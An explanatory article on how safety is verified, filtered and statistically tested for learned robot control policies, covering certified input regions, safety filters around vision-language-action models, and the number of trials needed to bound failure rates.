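Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into boxes and marks those where it estimates that the module obeys all the rules. These boxes form the certified region. When the robot is running, actions chosen for inputs in this region go straight to the motors. For other inputs, a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it breaks a rule.

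FEARL was tested on three simulated navigation tasks. In the first, a disc moves around a square arena to a coloured target. In the second, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot drives to a goal in a six-metre room with obstacles. In the third, a four-legged Unitree GO2 walks to a target in a 16-metre area. The Stretch 2 task has two versions, one with a custom controller and one with an existing VLA, SmolVLA. In the table, a violation is an attempt in which the robot hit something or left its area.

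| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any task. The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and engineers need to do it only once for each trained module. The shield can lower the success rate even when it replaces few actions. The SmolVLA version's success rate fell by about 12 percentage points when the shield replaced roughly one action in 90.

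The developers then moved an indoor policy to a real Stretch 2 without retraining it. This version had no overhead view of the room, and the tool certified 77.1% of its inputs. In 18 attempts with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never hit anything. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of attempts. In one case the position tracker failed, but the robot still avoided obstacles because the safety module relied on the laser scanner. This is good evidence for keeping the safety sensors separate. However, zero collisions in 18 attempts is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

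### How much the certificate guarantees

Three propositions connect the size of the certified region to the robot's behaviour. The first is the bound on violations given earlier, $\rho \cdot \bar d \cdot \mu$. The second bounds how often the robot is in the uncertified region, and therefore how often the shield can act, by the size of that region times $\bar d$, which measures how concentrated the robot's time is on any one spot. The third bounds the reward lost because of the shield, and this bound grows with the size of the uncertified region and the length of the attempt.

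These bounds are very weak with the experiment's numbers. ε-ProVe relies on random samples and aims, with 99.99% confidence, to keep $\rho$, the unsafe share of the certified region, to at most 0.5%. If the indoor SmolVLA robot spends its time evenly across all possible inputs, the first bound is then about 0.46% of steps. Even in this best case, the bound allows more than two forbidden actions in an attempt that lasts the full 500 steps.

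No real robot spreads its time so evenly. If each of the 11 distance readings uses only half its range in practice, the robot spends all its time in at most 1/2,048 of the space of readings. The concentration is then at least 2,048, and the bound exceeds 100%. The third proposition is also uninformative here, because its limit on the reward lost to the shield is at least 44 times the highest possible reward. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee the clean safety record seen in the tests.

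This weakness may be fixable. A strict verifier would reduce both $\rho$ and the first bound to zero, and would give a worst-case proof that the indoor safety module obeys its rules throughout the certified region. The module has fewer parameters than the aircraft networks that several tools verified completely, although it has 27 inputs instead of five.

Even then, the proof would cover rules about sensor readings, not collisions themselves. At a distance of 0.2 m, neighbouring laser rays are about 6 cm apart, so the scanner can miss a thin chair leg between them. It also measures at a single height, so it may miss a tabletop above that height. On the real robot, the software treats a missing reading as three metres of free space, which is dangerous if a surface returns no signal. The developers state that the guarantee assumes properly calibrated sensors.

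The argument that obeying the rules prevents collisions is also informal. It is reasonable for stationary obstacles, because the simulated robot moves at most 6 cm per time step and the rules apply from 20 cm away. But a person walking towards the robot covers about 33 cm in a time step of a quarter of a second, so they could start outside the rules' range and reach the robot within one time step.

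Extending the method to a robot arm would be much harder. These robots choose among three or four actions and never need to touch anything. An arm that clears a table has to touch cups and plates while staying clear of hands, and a distance reading of 2 cm is the same for both. The controller may be able to distinguish them, but it can pass that information to the safety module only through the context vector, and the safety rules must hold for every value of that vector. This requirement protects the robot from the VLA's errors, because if one value permitted contact, a mistaken controller could produce that value next to a hand. It also prevents the rules from depending on the VLA's identification of objects, even when that identification is correct.

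The developers acknowledge part of this limit. Their rules cannot forbid placing a glass near the edge of a table, because neither a laser scanner nor a position sensor can recognise a glass. Engineers could write the rule if they added a camera-based glass detector to the safety sensors, but the proof would then depend on the detector being right. Verifying the detector would again require a formula for every image of a glass.

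## Can a safety filter around the policy provide the guarantee?

FEARL verifies only the small part of a policy that picks the action. With a safety filter, engineers don't verify the policy at all and need to prove only that the filter works. The filter sits between the network and the motors, checks each proposed action for safety, and replaces any that fail.

The argument is short. Let $S$ be a set of safe states, and suppose that in every state $s$ in $S$ the robot has at least one action that keeps it in $S$. Write $\mathcal{A}(s)$ for all such actions and $F$ for the filter. If the robot starts in $S$, then

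$$F(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}(s) \;\text{ for every } s \in S \text{ and every proposal } a \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s_t \in S \;\text{ for every } t.$$

This conclusion does not depend on the policy, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers or its weights are updated. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, prove a property of this kind for their own filter, whose limits no learned score can override. They add that the property does not show that the robot will succeed and does not cover hazards missing from the filter's model.

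The hard part is computing $\mathcal{A}(s)$ in a real kitchen, and engineers have tried several ways of doing it.

### Moving only in permitted directions

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a layer called ATACOM to two generalist policies, π0 and Octo. Engineers first write each rule as a smooth function of the robot's state. At every moment, the layer works out the directions in which the robot can move without breaking any rule, and converts the policy's action into

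$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}.$$

The matrix $B(s)$ maps the action to the permitted directions. The drift term cancels any motion that would by itself carry the robot over a limit, and the error term pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit.

Take a gripper $d$ metres above a table that it must not hit. In a simplified version of the calculation, the layer leaves sideways movement alone and multiplies the downward speed by

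$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{10d} - 1.$$

If the policy commands a descent at 20 cm/s, the gripper moves at almost full speed when it is 30 cm above the table, at 11 cm/s when it is 5 cm above and at 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm above. It never reaches the table, however long the policy commands the descent. The general proof establishes forward invariance, as barrier functions do, and also shows that a limited disturbance can push the robot only a limited distance past the limit a rule sets.

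On a real arm, Tölle and colleagues covered the robot with virtual spheres, put a virtual box around each obstacle, and had the safety layer keep the spheres out of the boxes. π0 supplied 15 actions a second, and the layer corrected them 60 times a second. In three pick-and-place tasks, every movement with the layer was safe, whereas without it the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The average success rate was about the same, but it rose on the easiest task, because the arm grasped fruit more accurately when it didn't hit the table, and fell on the most cluttered one. Picking up a ball next to a cardboard box took 30 seconds with the layer and 23 without it.

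The group's earlier paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), tested the layer on a robot playing air hockey. Without the layer, the Octo policy's violations got worse as training continued, although all the demonstrations were safe. With the layer, the robot stayed within its limits at every stage of training, as expected if the proof does not depend on the policy.

The boxes are the weak point. The researchers drew them by hand and needed several depth cameras to place them. The boxes also have to change with the instruction. For example, the box around a pear keeps the robot away from it while fetching an apple, but has to be removed when somebody asks for the pear.

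### The smallest correction

ATACOM reshapes actions all the time. A filter based on a barrier function normally steps in only when an action is unsafe, and then picks the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2.$$

The filter's calculation is quick for a single command, but it works less well with a policy that plans 50 actions at once. If the filter changes the tenth action to avoid a glass, the remaining 40 were planned for a path the robot is no longer on.

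Flow matching, which many VLAs use to turn random noise into a chunk of actions, allows an earlier correction. If the network refines the noise in $K$ steps, the filter can add a small term $u_k$ to each:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(x_k, o) + u_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the unfinished chunk, $o$ is the observation and $v_\theta$ is the network's own refinement. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) chooses the smallest $u_k$ that keeps the chunk inside a tube that starts wide and narrows to the permitted set. With five steps and a required clearance of 5 cm, for example, the chunk might need 1 cm after the first step, 2 cm after the second, and so on. Most of the correction then comes while the chunk is still mostly noise, so the network can build a coherent movement around the correction. The paper proves that the finished sample always satisfies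 the constraint, and reports that it did in every test, including some with robot policies.

Both versions need a measure that indicates which motions make the robot safer. The distance to a glass works because it grows as the gripper moves away. *CS-Pi* (2026) points out that many constraints have only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the arm touches the glass. Such an answer gives the filter no gradient to follow. Neither does a vision-language model that labels a scene "dangerous" without indicating what would make it less so.

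The nearest safe action can also keep the robot from finishing its task. Suppose a drawer handle is directly behind a wine glass. The policy proposes moving straight ahead, and the nearest permitted action is to stop just short of the glass. The camera image from there is almost the same, so the policy proposes the same movement and the filter blocks it again. This cycle repeats, so the robot never opens the drawer, although it is provably safe.

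### Crossing out actions

Some policies choose actions the way language models choose words, by scoring each item on a fixed list. A filter can then remove the unsafe items before the policy chooses. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) did this for three generalist navigation policies. At each step, a simple motion model predicts where each action would take the robot. If the resulting path would break a rule, the filter sets that action's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. For example, if the policy gives "forward" 70%, "left" 20% and "right" 10%, and "forward" leads into a forbidden area, the robot turns left with probability 67% and right with probability 33%.

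The rules are formulas in signal temporal logic, so they can depend on what the robot has already done. One rule forbids the robot from entering one area before it has visited another, which might suit a hospital robot that has to cross a disinfectant mat before it enters a ward. A softer version of the filter raises the scores of actions that stay further from breaking a rule, but rules out no action, in case the motion model is wrong.

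The table averages the results in simulated homes over three policies and three rules, with 200 attempts for each combination.

| Method | Obeyed the rule | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Replace a forbidden action with a safe default, such as turning on the spot | 100% | 71.3% |
| Cross out forbidden actions | 100% | 73.9% |
| Lower the scores of risky actions | 91.6% | 78.4% |

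Ruling out actions works better than substituting a default action because the robot then takes the policy's next choice. It still lowers the success rate by seven percentage points. When Kapoor and colleagues added errors of about 1 cm and one degree per step to the motion model, the robots obeyed the rules only slightly less often.

These perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The forbidden areas are regions on a map, the simulator supplies the robot's position, and turning on the spot is nearly always allowed, so the filter rarely runs out of permitted actions. An arm holding a full saucepan may have no equally harmless action. The method also needs a list of actions with scores, which a flow-matching policy such as π0.7 does not produce. When Kapoor and colleagues added the filter to SafeVLA's trained policy, with rules about fragile and dangerous objects, the average safety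 cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015, but some violations remained even with the hard version.

### Reachability inside a learned model

All these filters need object positions and rules about them. Latent filters try to work from camera images instead. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$ and estimates the next list for each action. A second function, $h(z)$, is negative when the scene counts as a failure. The filter then looks for the function that satisfies

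$$V(z) = \min\Big\{h(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the world model. This is the reachability calculation used for aircraft, except that both the dynamics and the unsafe set come from training. In principle it can cover a spill or a collapsing stack, for which nobody has written equations.

Tabbara and colleagues made the filter depend on a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", so that it doesn't have to be retrained for every new rule. Their filter takes $z$ from the vision-language part of π0.5, which reads the images and the sentence together. It learns to score the safety of each action from simulated attempts, without an explicit world model. If the policy's action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and, among those that score high enough, picks the one nearest to the original.

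The filter was tested on simple controllers designed to ignore the safety instruction. In a task that involved moving a block past objects, the unfiltered robot always finished but collided in 76% of 50 scenes. With the filter, it collided in 46% and finished in only 40%. In a wiping task, the filter reduced the collision rate from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. Poor vision explains only part of these results. When the simulator gave the filter the exact position of every object, the collision rate in the block task stayed at 46%, and the wiping robot removed only 9% of the dirt.

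The filter did respond to the words. In scenes with two objects, it let the robot touch the forbidden object in 26% of attempts and the other in 74%. With objects absent from its training, the rate for the forbidden object doubled to 52%.

A person or program also has to supply $h$ by deciding which scenes count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges on 250 simulated scenes in which the robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid, and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures and correctly cleared 95.2% of the other scenes. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless scenes. Two models caught none. The team therefore trained its filter on exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a home would not have. Newer models, including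 Gemini Robotics ER 2, were not tested and may be better judges.

### What the proofs rest on

According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), the guarantee from constrained decoding is relative to the encoded constraint and the interface. The other designs have similar limits.

| Design | What the mathematics proves | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| ATACOM | The robot stays within the listed rules, and limited disturbances cause only limited violations | The state and equations of motion are accurate, each hazard has a smooth formula, and every obstacle's box is in the right place |
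| Smallest correction, including inside flow matching | Each corrected action or chunk lies in the permitted set | Object positions and the motion model are accurate enough for that set to exclude every harmful action |
| Crossing out actions | The predicted path obeys the temporal-logic rules | The robot's position, the map of forbidden areas and the motion model are right, and at least one action is left |
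| Latent filter | An exact solution would keep the predicted scene out of the failure set whenever that is possible. A trained approximation has no such proof | The world model predicts the real consequences, the judge recognises every failure, and the network's errors are small |

Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the instruction. Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that the model of the robot is conservative and that space the sensors report as free is free to the sensor's stated confidence. Their guarantee does not cover unexpected loads, blind spots or soft obstacles.

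A small error in one of these inputs can outweigh any amount of rigour elsewhere. Suppose a filter blocks every action that its judge calls dangerous, and someone has proved that it never fails to do so. The judge misses 2% of hazards, and the robot meets five hazards a day. On average, the number that get through is

$$0.02 \times 5 = 0.1 \text{ a day},$$

or one every ten days. To let through only one a year, the judge would have to miss no more than about 0.05%. A judge that misses 43.6%, as the best one did in Tabbara and colleagues' test, would let through about two a day. Their test counted any disturbance of a forbidden object, so many of these misses would do little harm, but the filter has no way of knowing which ones.

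### Seeing danger and finding a way out

A filter also has to offer the robot a safer action. A barrier function provides both a warning and an alternative, because its slope shows which direction is safer, but a learned judge may provide only the warning. Bolla (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*.

The experiment relies on a VLA sampling its actions at random. At each decision, the filter predicts the result of the policy's first chunk of actions. If the result looks unsafe, the filter draws 15 more chunks and executes the one with the fewest predicted violations. Bolla first gave the filter a perfect world model, an exact copy of the simulator. On LIBERO-10, a group of simulated household tasks, the share of π0.5's attempts without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Violations included pushing the wrong object by more than 5 mm and tilting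 a carried object too far.

Bolla then trained networks, called critics, to predict violations in place of the simulator. Their detection score is the probability that a critic rates a randomly chosen dangerous case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic given only the scene, and not the proposed action, also scored 0.864. The high scores therefore came from recognizing dangerous scenes. When the critics compared 16 possible actions in a single scene, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560.

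A critic can predict danger without being able to identify a safe action. In scenes where the policy's first choice was unsafe and at least one other option was safe, the best critic picked a safe action 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. Better training data may help, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe options, and all came from one policy.

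Choosing a safe action also requires much more accurate information than detecting a dangerous one. Bolla added errors to the object positions given to the simulator. With a typical error of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected nearly every dangerous decision, scoring 0.95, but the share of safe choices fell from 100% to 61%. In full attempts at the tasks, an error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on one group of tasks and 34% on another. Kapoor and colleagues' navigating robots tolerated errors of a centimetre per step, but an arm working among cups has far less room for error.

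A filter that only chooses among the policy's suggested actions sometimes has no safe option. On one group of tasks, in 43% of the decisions where π0.5's first action was unsafe, all 64 sampled actions were unsafe. Drawing another 64 helped in only 6% of these cases, whereas small deliberate changes to the first movement helped in 77%. Two simple escape movements, which lifted the gripper by about 2 cm, recovered most of the filter's benefit even without ranking the policy's other suggestions. A filter therefore needs its own escape movements, and for a generalist robot these would have to be suitable near hot oil, ladders and pets as well as cups on a table.

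The filter was also too slow on Bolla's computer. It needed five to eight seconds whenever the first action looked unsafe, but the robot has to make a new decision every quarter of a second.

### Safe because it never finishes

A filter can improve a robot's safety figures by preventing it from doing its job. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* calls an action a safe dead end if it breaks no rule but leaves the policy no chance of finishing safely. The paper derives a way to take this into account. In its simplest form, the filter should choose action $a$ with a probability proportional to

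$$\pi(a) \times \Pr[\text{the robot finishes safely} \mid a],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the policy's own probability for that action. If the policy gives 60% to a dead end and 10% to a slow detour that works half the time, the dead end scores 0 and the detour 0.05. An ordinary filter that checks only the next movement would allow both, and the robot would usually take the dead end.

Nobody can compute the second factor exactly in a real home, so the paper's practical method, VICS-G, approximates it from recent events, such as whether the same movement has just failed. It intervenes only in certain cases, such as when the policy is about to repeat a failed movement. The researchers compared it with a filter modelled on the softer version of SafeDec, using one of SafeVLA's policies. The robot had to find an object and pick it up in a simulated home, with small errors added to its movements. It made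 688 attempts with each method.

| Method | Finished | Finished with no violation | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 55.1% | 28.6% | 4.33 |
| Filter modelled on SafeDec | 37.8% | 23.1% | 1.98 |
| VICS-G | 55.7% | 28.9% | 3.64 |

The SafeDec-style filter more than halved the safety cost, but fewer attempts were both safe and successful. Some of the reduction in cost came from attempts that ended early. The filter lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points across six combinations of task and policy, tested without the added movement errors. VICS-G kept the success rate within 2.5 points of the policy's own, but reduced the safety cost by much less. It also relied on the simulator for safety costs and distances to the target.

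A safety filter can reduce violations without greatly reducing the number of tasks a robot completes. With Bolla's exact simulator, the share of LIBERO-10 tasks that π0.5 finished fell from 88% to 83%, but the share it finished without a violation rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. How many completed tasks are lost seems to depend heavily on how well the filter can predict what happens next.

Zhong and colleagues try to get some of this benefit without trusting the prediction. Their hard filter decides which actions are allowed, and a learned model only ranks the allowed ones. In 600 simulated attempts, this raised the success rate by seven percentage points over the hard filter alone. If no action is allowed, the robot brakes. It can then back up to the last state with an allowed action, generate new proposals or ask a person for help. They insist on reporting how often each of these happens. Their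 guarantee assumes that braking is always safe, which is more reasonable for a wheeled base than for an arm.

### A separate guard, or safety throughout?

Roboticists disagree about how much to rely on filters. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for guards that are separate from the policy. They write that a policy will meet new hazards and make mistakes however well it is trained, and that without a separate guard, nothing prevents those mistakes from reaching the motors. Engineers can also test, replace and update a separate guard without retraining the policy.

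One proposal uses two gates that the policy cannot bypass. A decision gate rejects plans that make no sense in context, and an action gate enforces physical limits on each movement. The two gates have to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. If the gates coordinate, the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it 1 m from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 m. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away.

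Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should design for safety from the start rather than add it to a capable robot later. They say safety has to influence the training data, which should include failures and rare events, as well as the robot's memory, sensors and hardware. A soft arm, for instance, would do less damage if all the software failed. They see guardrails as a final, complementary layer, and warn that these may need to be "safety generalists", with an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. They also point out that splitting a robot into layers can create new dangers, because parts that work well separately may differ in timing or in how they represent the scene.

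Kim and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues agree more than their titles suggest. Both groups want guardrails, and Kim and colleagues present them as a complement to training. They differ mainly over whether a separate guard can provide most of the protection, which depends on whether it can be much simpler than the policy it protects.

A safety filter can clearly provide the guarantee for some hazards. A speed limit or a fence around the work area needs a few sensors and a short program, and engineers can prove a good deal about both. A filter that has to recognise spoiled food, a loose jar lid or a frightened visitor needs much of the policy's knowledge, which makes it as hard to verify as the policy. Its job may still be easier, because judging a movement takes less skill than making one. For example, a person who can't cook can see that a towel is on the stove. But the filter also has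 to get the towel off safely, and Bolla's critics were poor at that kind of choice.

A learned guard may also fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations and the guard misses 2% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 0.02% of situations. But if both networks learned from similar web data, the guard might miss half of the policy's dangerous actions, and the rate would be 0.5%, which is 25 times as high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for ways to measure how often two models fail together. Without such a measurement, a maker has no basis for multiplying the two error rates.

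## How much can testing prove?

A maker that can't calculate how often its policy and its guard will fail together can instead run the whole robot many times and count the failures. This requires no equations of motion, no mathematical model of the robot's surroundings and no access to the network's parameters. The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the maker wants to rule out and with what confidence, not on the size of the network.

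### A clean record

Suppose a robot fails each attempt with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets through $n$ attempts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it has done so, the tester can reject every value of $p$ that would have made this record less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so at 95% confidence

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

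Fifty clean attempts therefore show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. At a rate of 5.8%, a robot that clears the table three times a day would fail about once every six days. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean attempts, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A single failure raises the number of attempts needed to support a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to about 4,740. The robot must also fail much less often than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 2,000 attempts on average, which is half the 0.1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 attempts without a failure. Even if it averages one failure in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

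Most real tests include failures. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the tightest possible lower bound on the success rate from any number of successes. The usual formula, Clopper-Pearson, gives a bound slightly lower than necessary because successes come in whole numbers. The paper's method corrects this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which helps most in small tests. The drawback is that two testers with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

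Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. Testers break this assumption if they keep testing until the results look good, or if they start in daylight and finish after sunset. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise testers to write down, before the first attempt, how many attempts they will make and the rule for choosing starting conditions.

### One task or a hundred

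A policy with an average success rate of 99% over 100 tasks may always succeed at 99 of them and always fail at the other. If that task is turning off the stove, the high average doesn't make the policy safe.

Testers can bound the average failure rate by picking a task at random for each attempt. If 2,995 such attempts produce no failures, the average failure rate is at most 0.1%, but one of the hundred tasks could still fail 10% of the time. Each task gets only about 30 attempts, too few to reveal much about it. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for generalist policies, has the same problem. With ten attempts per task, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so the benchmark reports averages. For conclusions about single tasks, *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 attempts each, which still leaves an uncertainty of ten points either way.

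A buyer who wants a limit of 0.1% on every task needs 100 separate bounds. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about five of them could be. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tasks. Each bound may then be wrong with probability 0.05/100, or 0.0005, and each task needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.999} \approx 7{,}600$$

clean attempts. That makes 760,000 in all. At five minutes each, they take some 63,000 robot-hours, more than seven years for one robot working day and night. The correction accounts for a factor of only about 2.5, and the rest of the increase comes from the number of tasks. For the 10,000 combinations of instruction and kitchen considered earlier, the same calculation gives 122 million attempts.

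Almost no robot would pass such a test. To have a 90% chance of completing 760,000 attempts without a failure, a robot would have to fail less than once in about seven million attempts, a rate thousands of times lower than the one claimed. A more realistic plan would allow a few failures per task but require even more attempts.

The maker could save work by pooling similar tasks, such as picking up a cup and picking up a mug. The guarantee would then assume that success with cups is good evidence about mugs, and somebody would have to check that assumption.

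### Harm by the hour

Injuries are easier to count by the hour than by the attempt. If harm occurs at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, a robot avoids it for $T$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. By the same reasoning as before, a clean record shows at 95% confidence that

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{T}.$$

Machinery standards allow the circuits that stop an industrial robot to fail roughly once in a million hours. To show that a robot causes less than one injury in a million hours, its maker needs about 3 million hours of testing without an injury. That would take one robot more than 340 years, or 1,000 robots working around the clock about four months. A single injury would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

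Spreading the hours over a fleet assumes that a new robot is as dangerous as an old one. Each of the 1,000 robots would run for only 3,000 hours, so the test would miss a gripper that starts dropping things after 10,000. In a survey of robot hands, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) finds that evidence about long-term reliability is still limited.

Some tests also need participants who are hard to recruit. Establishing a limit on injuries to toddlers requires attempts with toddlers nearby, and few parents would let their children take part while the robot's safety is still in question.

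### Careful trials at Toyota

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Toyota Research Institute compared pretrained and single-task policies in one of the most careful robot trials so far.

For each starting arrangement of objects, every policy was run once, in random order, so that gradual changes such as fading daylight would not favour one policy. The operator did not know which policy was in control, and so could not favour the one they hoped would win. Between runs, the operator put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a stored image.

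Each policy made 50 real attempts at each task under each set of conditions, more than most robotics papers report. The confidence interval for a success rate is still usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, adds that even Toyota's team did not base its numbers of attempts on a target precision.

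The trials also showed that a good average can hide frequent failure on one task. Pretraining gave good results overall, but the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out in 89 of 200 attempts at turning a cup upside down in simulation.

Scoring errors limit what such a test can prove. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the real rollouts and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of those. This hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, as Toyota intended. But in a test meant to show a failure rate below 0.1%, 2,995 attempts would produce about 69 disputed results at that rate, and a single real failure among them would invalidate the claim.

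### Stopping early

Testers would like to stop testing when the answer looks clear and continue when it doesn't. With an ordinary statistical test, this is a form of p-hacking, because every extra look at the data raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a method that lets testers compare two policies and check the results after every attempt. The testers first choose a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%. STEP spreads this chance evenly over the attempts and calculates beforehand how lopsided the results must be at each point to justify stopping. In the paper's experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier methods of this kind.

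The researchers tested two versions of a towel-folding policy, saved at different points in the same training run, on a real robot. The earlier version succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts and the later one in 92%. STEP could have distinguished them after about 20 attempts each. Small differences still take many attempts to detect. Two generalist policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, and 100 attempts each were not enough to distinguish them statistically. A conventional test would need nearly 400 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

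STEP's 2026 successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an apple but failing to slice it. As Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, explain, the method accumulates evidence multiplicatively, much like a gambler who keeps betting that the new policy is better. The gambler starts with one unit of money, $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of attempts has

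$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_n^{\text{new}} - r_n^{\text{old}})\big),$$

where $r_n^{\text{new}}$ and $r_n^{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ is the fraction of the money at stake. If the new policy is no better, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as $X_n$ reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false result. With half the money at stake each time, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6.

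Snyder and colleagues reran the analysis of ten comparisons from the Toyota trials. The table shows how many attempts each method would have used.

| Method | Real attempts | Simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of attempts | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

These savings are useful to developers, who often have to decide which of two versions to keep. They are less useful to a buyer, because the better of two policies may still be bad, and a policy can earn more partial credit without finishing more tasks.

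Stopping early also doesn't help to prove that failures are very rare. A robot that fails once in a thousand attempts has more than a 5% chance of getting through fewer than 2,995 attempts without a failure. No method that relies only on counting failures can avoid this limit.

Testers can also save attempts by choosing them more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to guide which combinations of camera angle, table height and object position to test, within a limit of 100 real attempts. Because these attempts are no longer a random sample, the result depends on the model as well as on the attempts.

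### Correcting a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but its results may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduce SureSim, which uses a small number of real attempts to correct the simulator's results.

The testers draw $n + N$ scenes at random and recreate all of them in simulation. They also try $n$ of the scenes on the real robot. Write $f_i$ for the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ for the real one, and number the scenes so that those with both scores come first. The estimate of the real average is

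$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

The second term, the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated scores. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of all the simulated scenes. In the 60 scenes scored both in reality and in simulation, it succeeds 48 times in reality and 45 times in simulation. The rectifier is 3/60, or five percentage points, and adding it to 70% gives an estimate of 75%. A biased simulator doesn't bias the estimate, because the rectifier cancels the simulator's bias on average.

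The rectifier comes from only $n$ scenes, however, so it has an uncertainty of its own. SureSim saves real attempts only if the difference $Y_i - f_i$ varies less than $Y_i$ does. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, this requires a correlation between them of

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_Y},$$

or more than 0.5 when both vary by the same amount. The simulator therefore has to get the right scenes right, not just the right average.

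Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on two robot policies, using about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and up to 2,100 simulated ones. They used 60 paired scenes, gave partial credit and set the confidence level at 90%. One policy had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real attempts saved |
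|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy with other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

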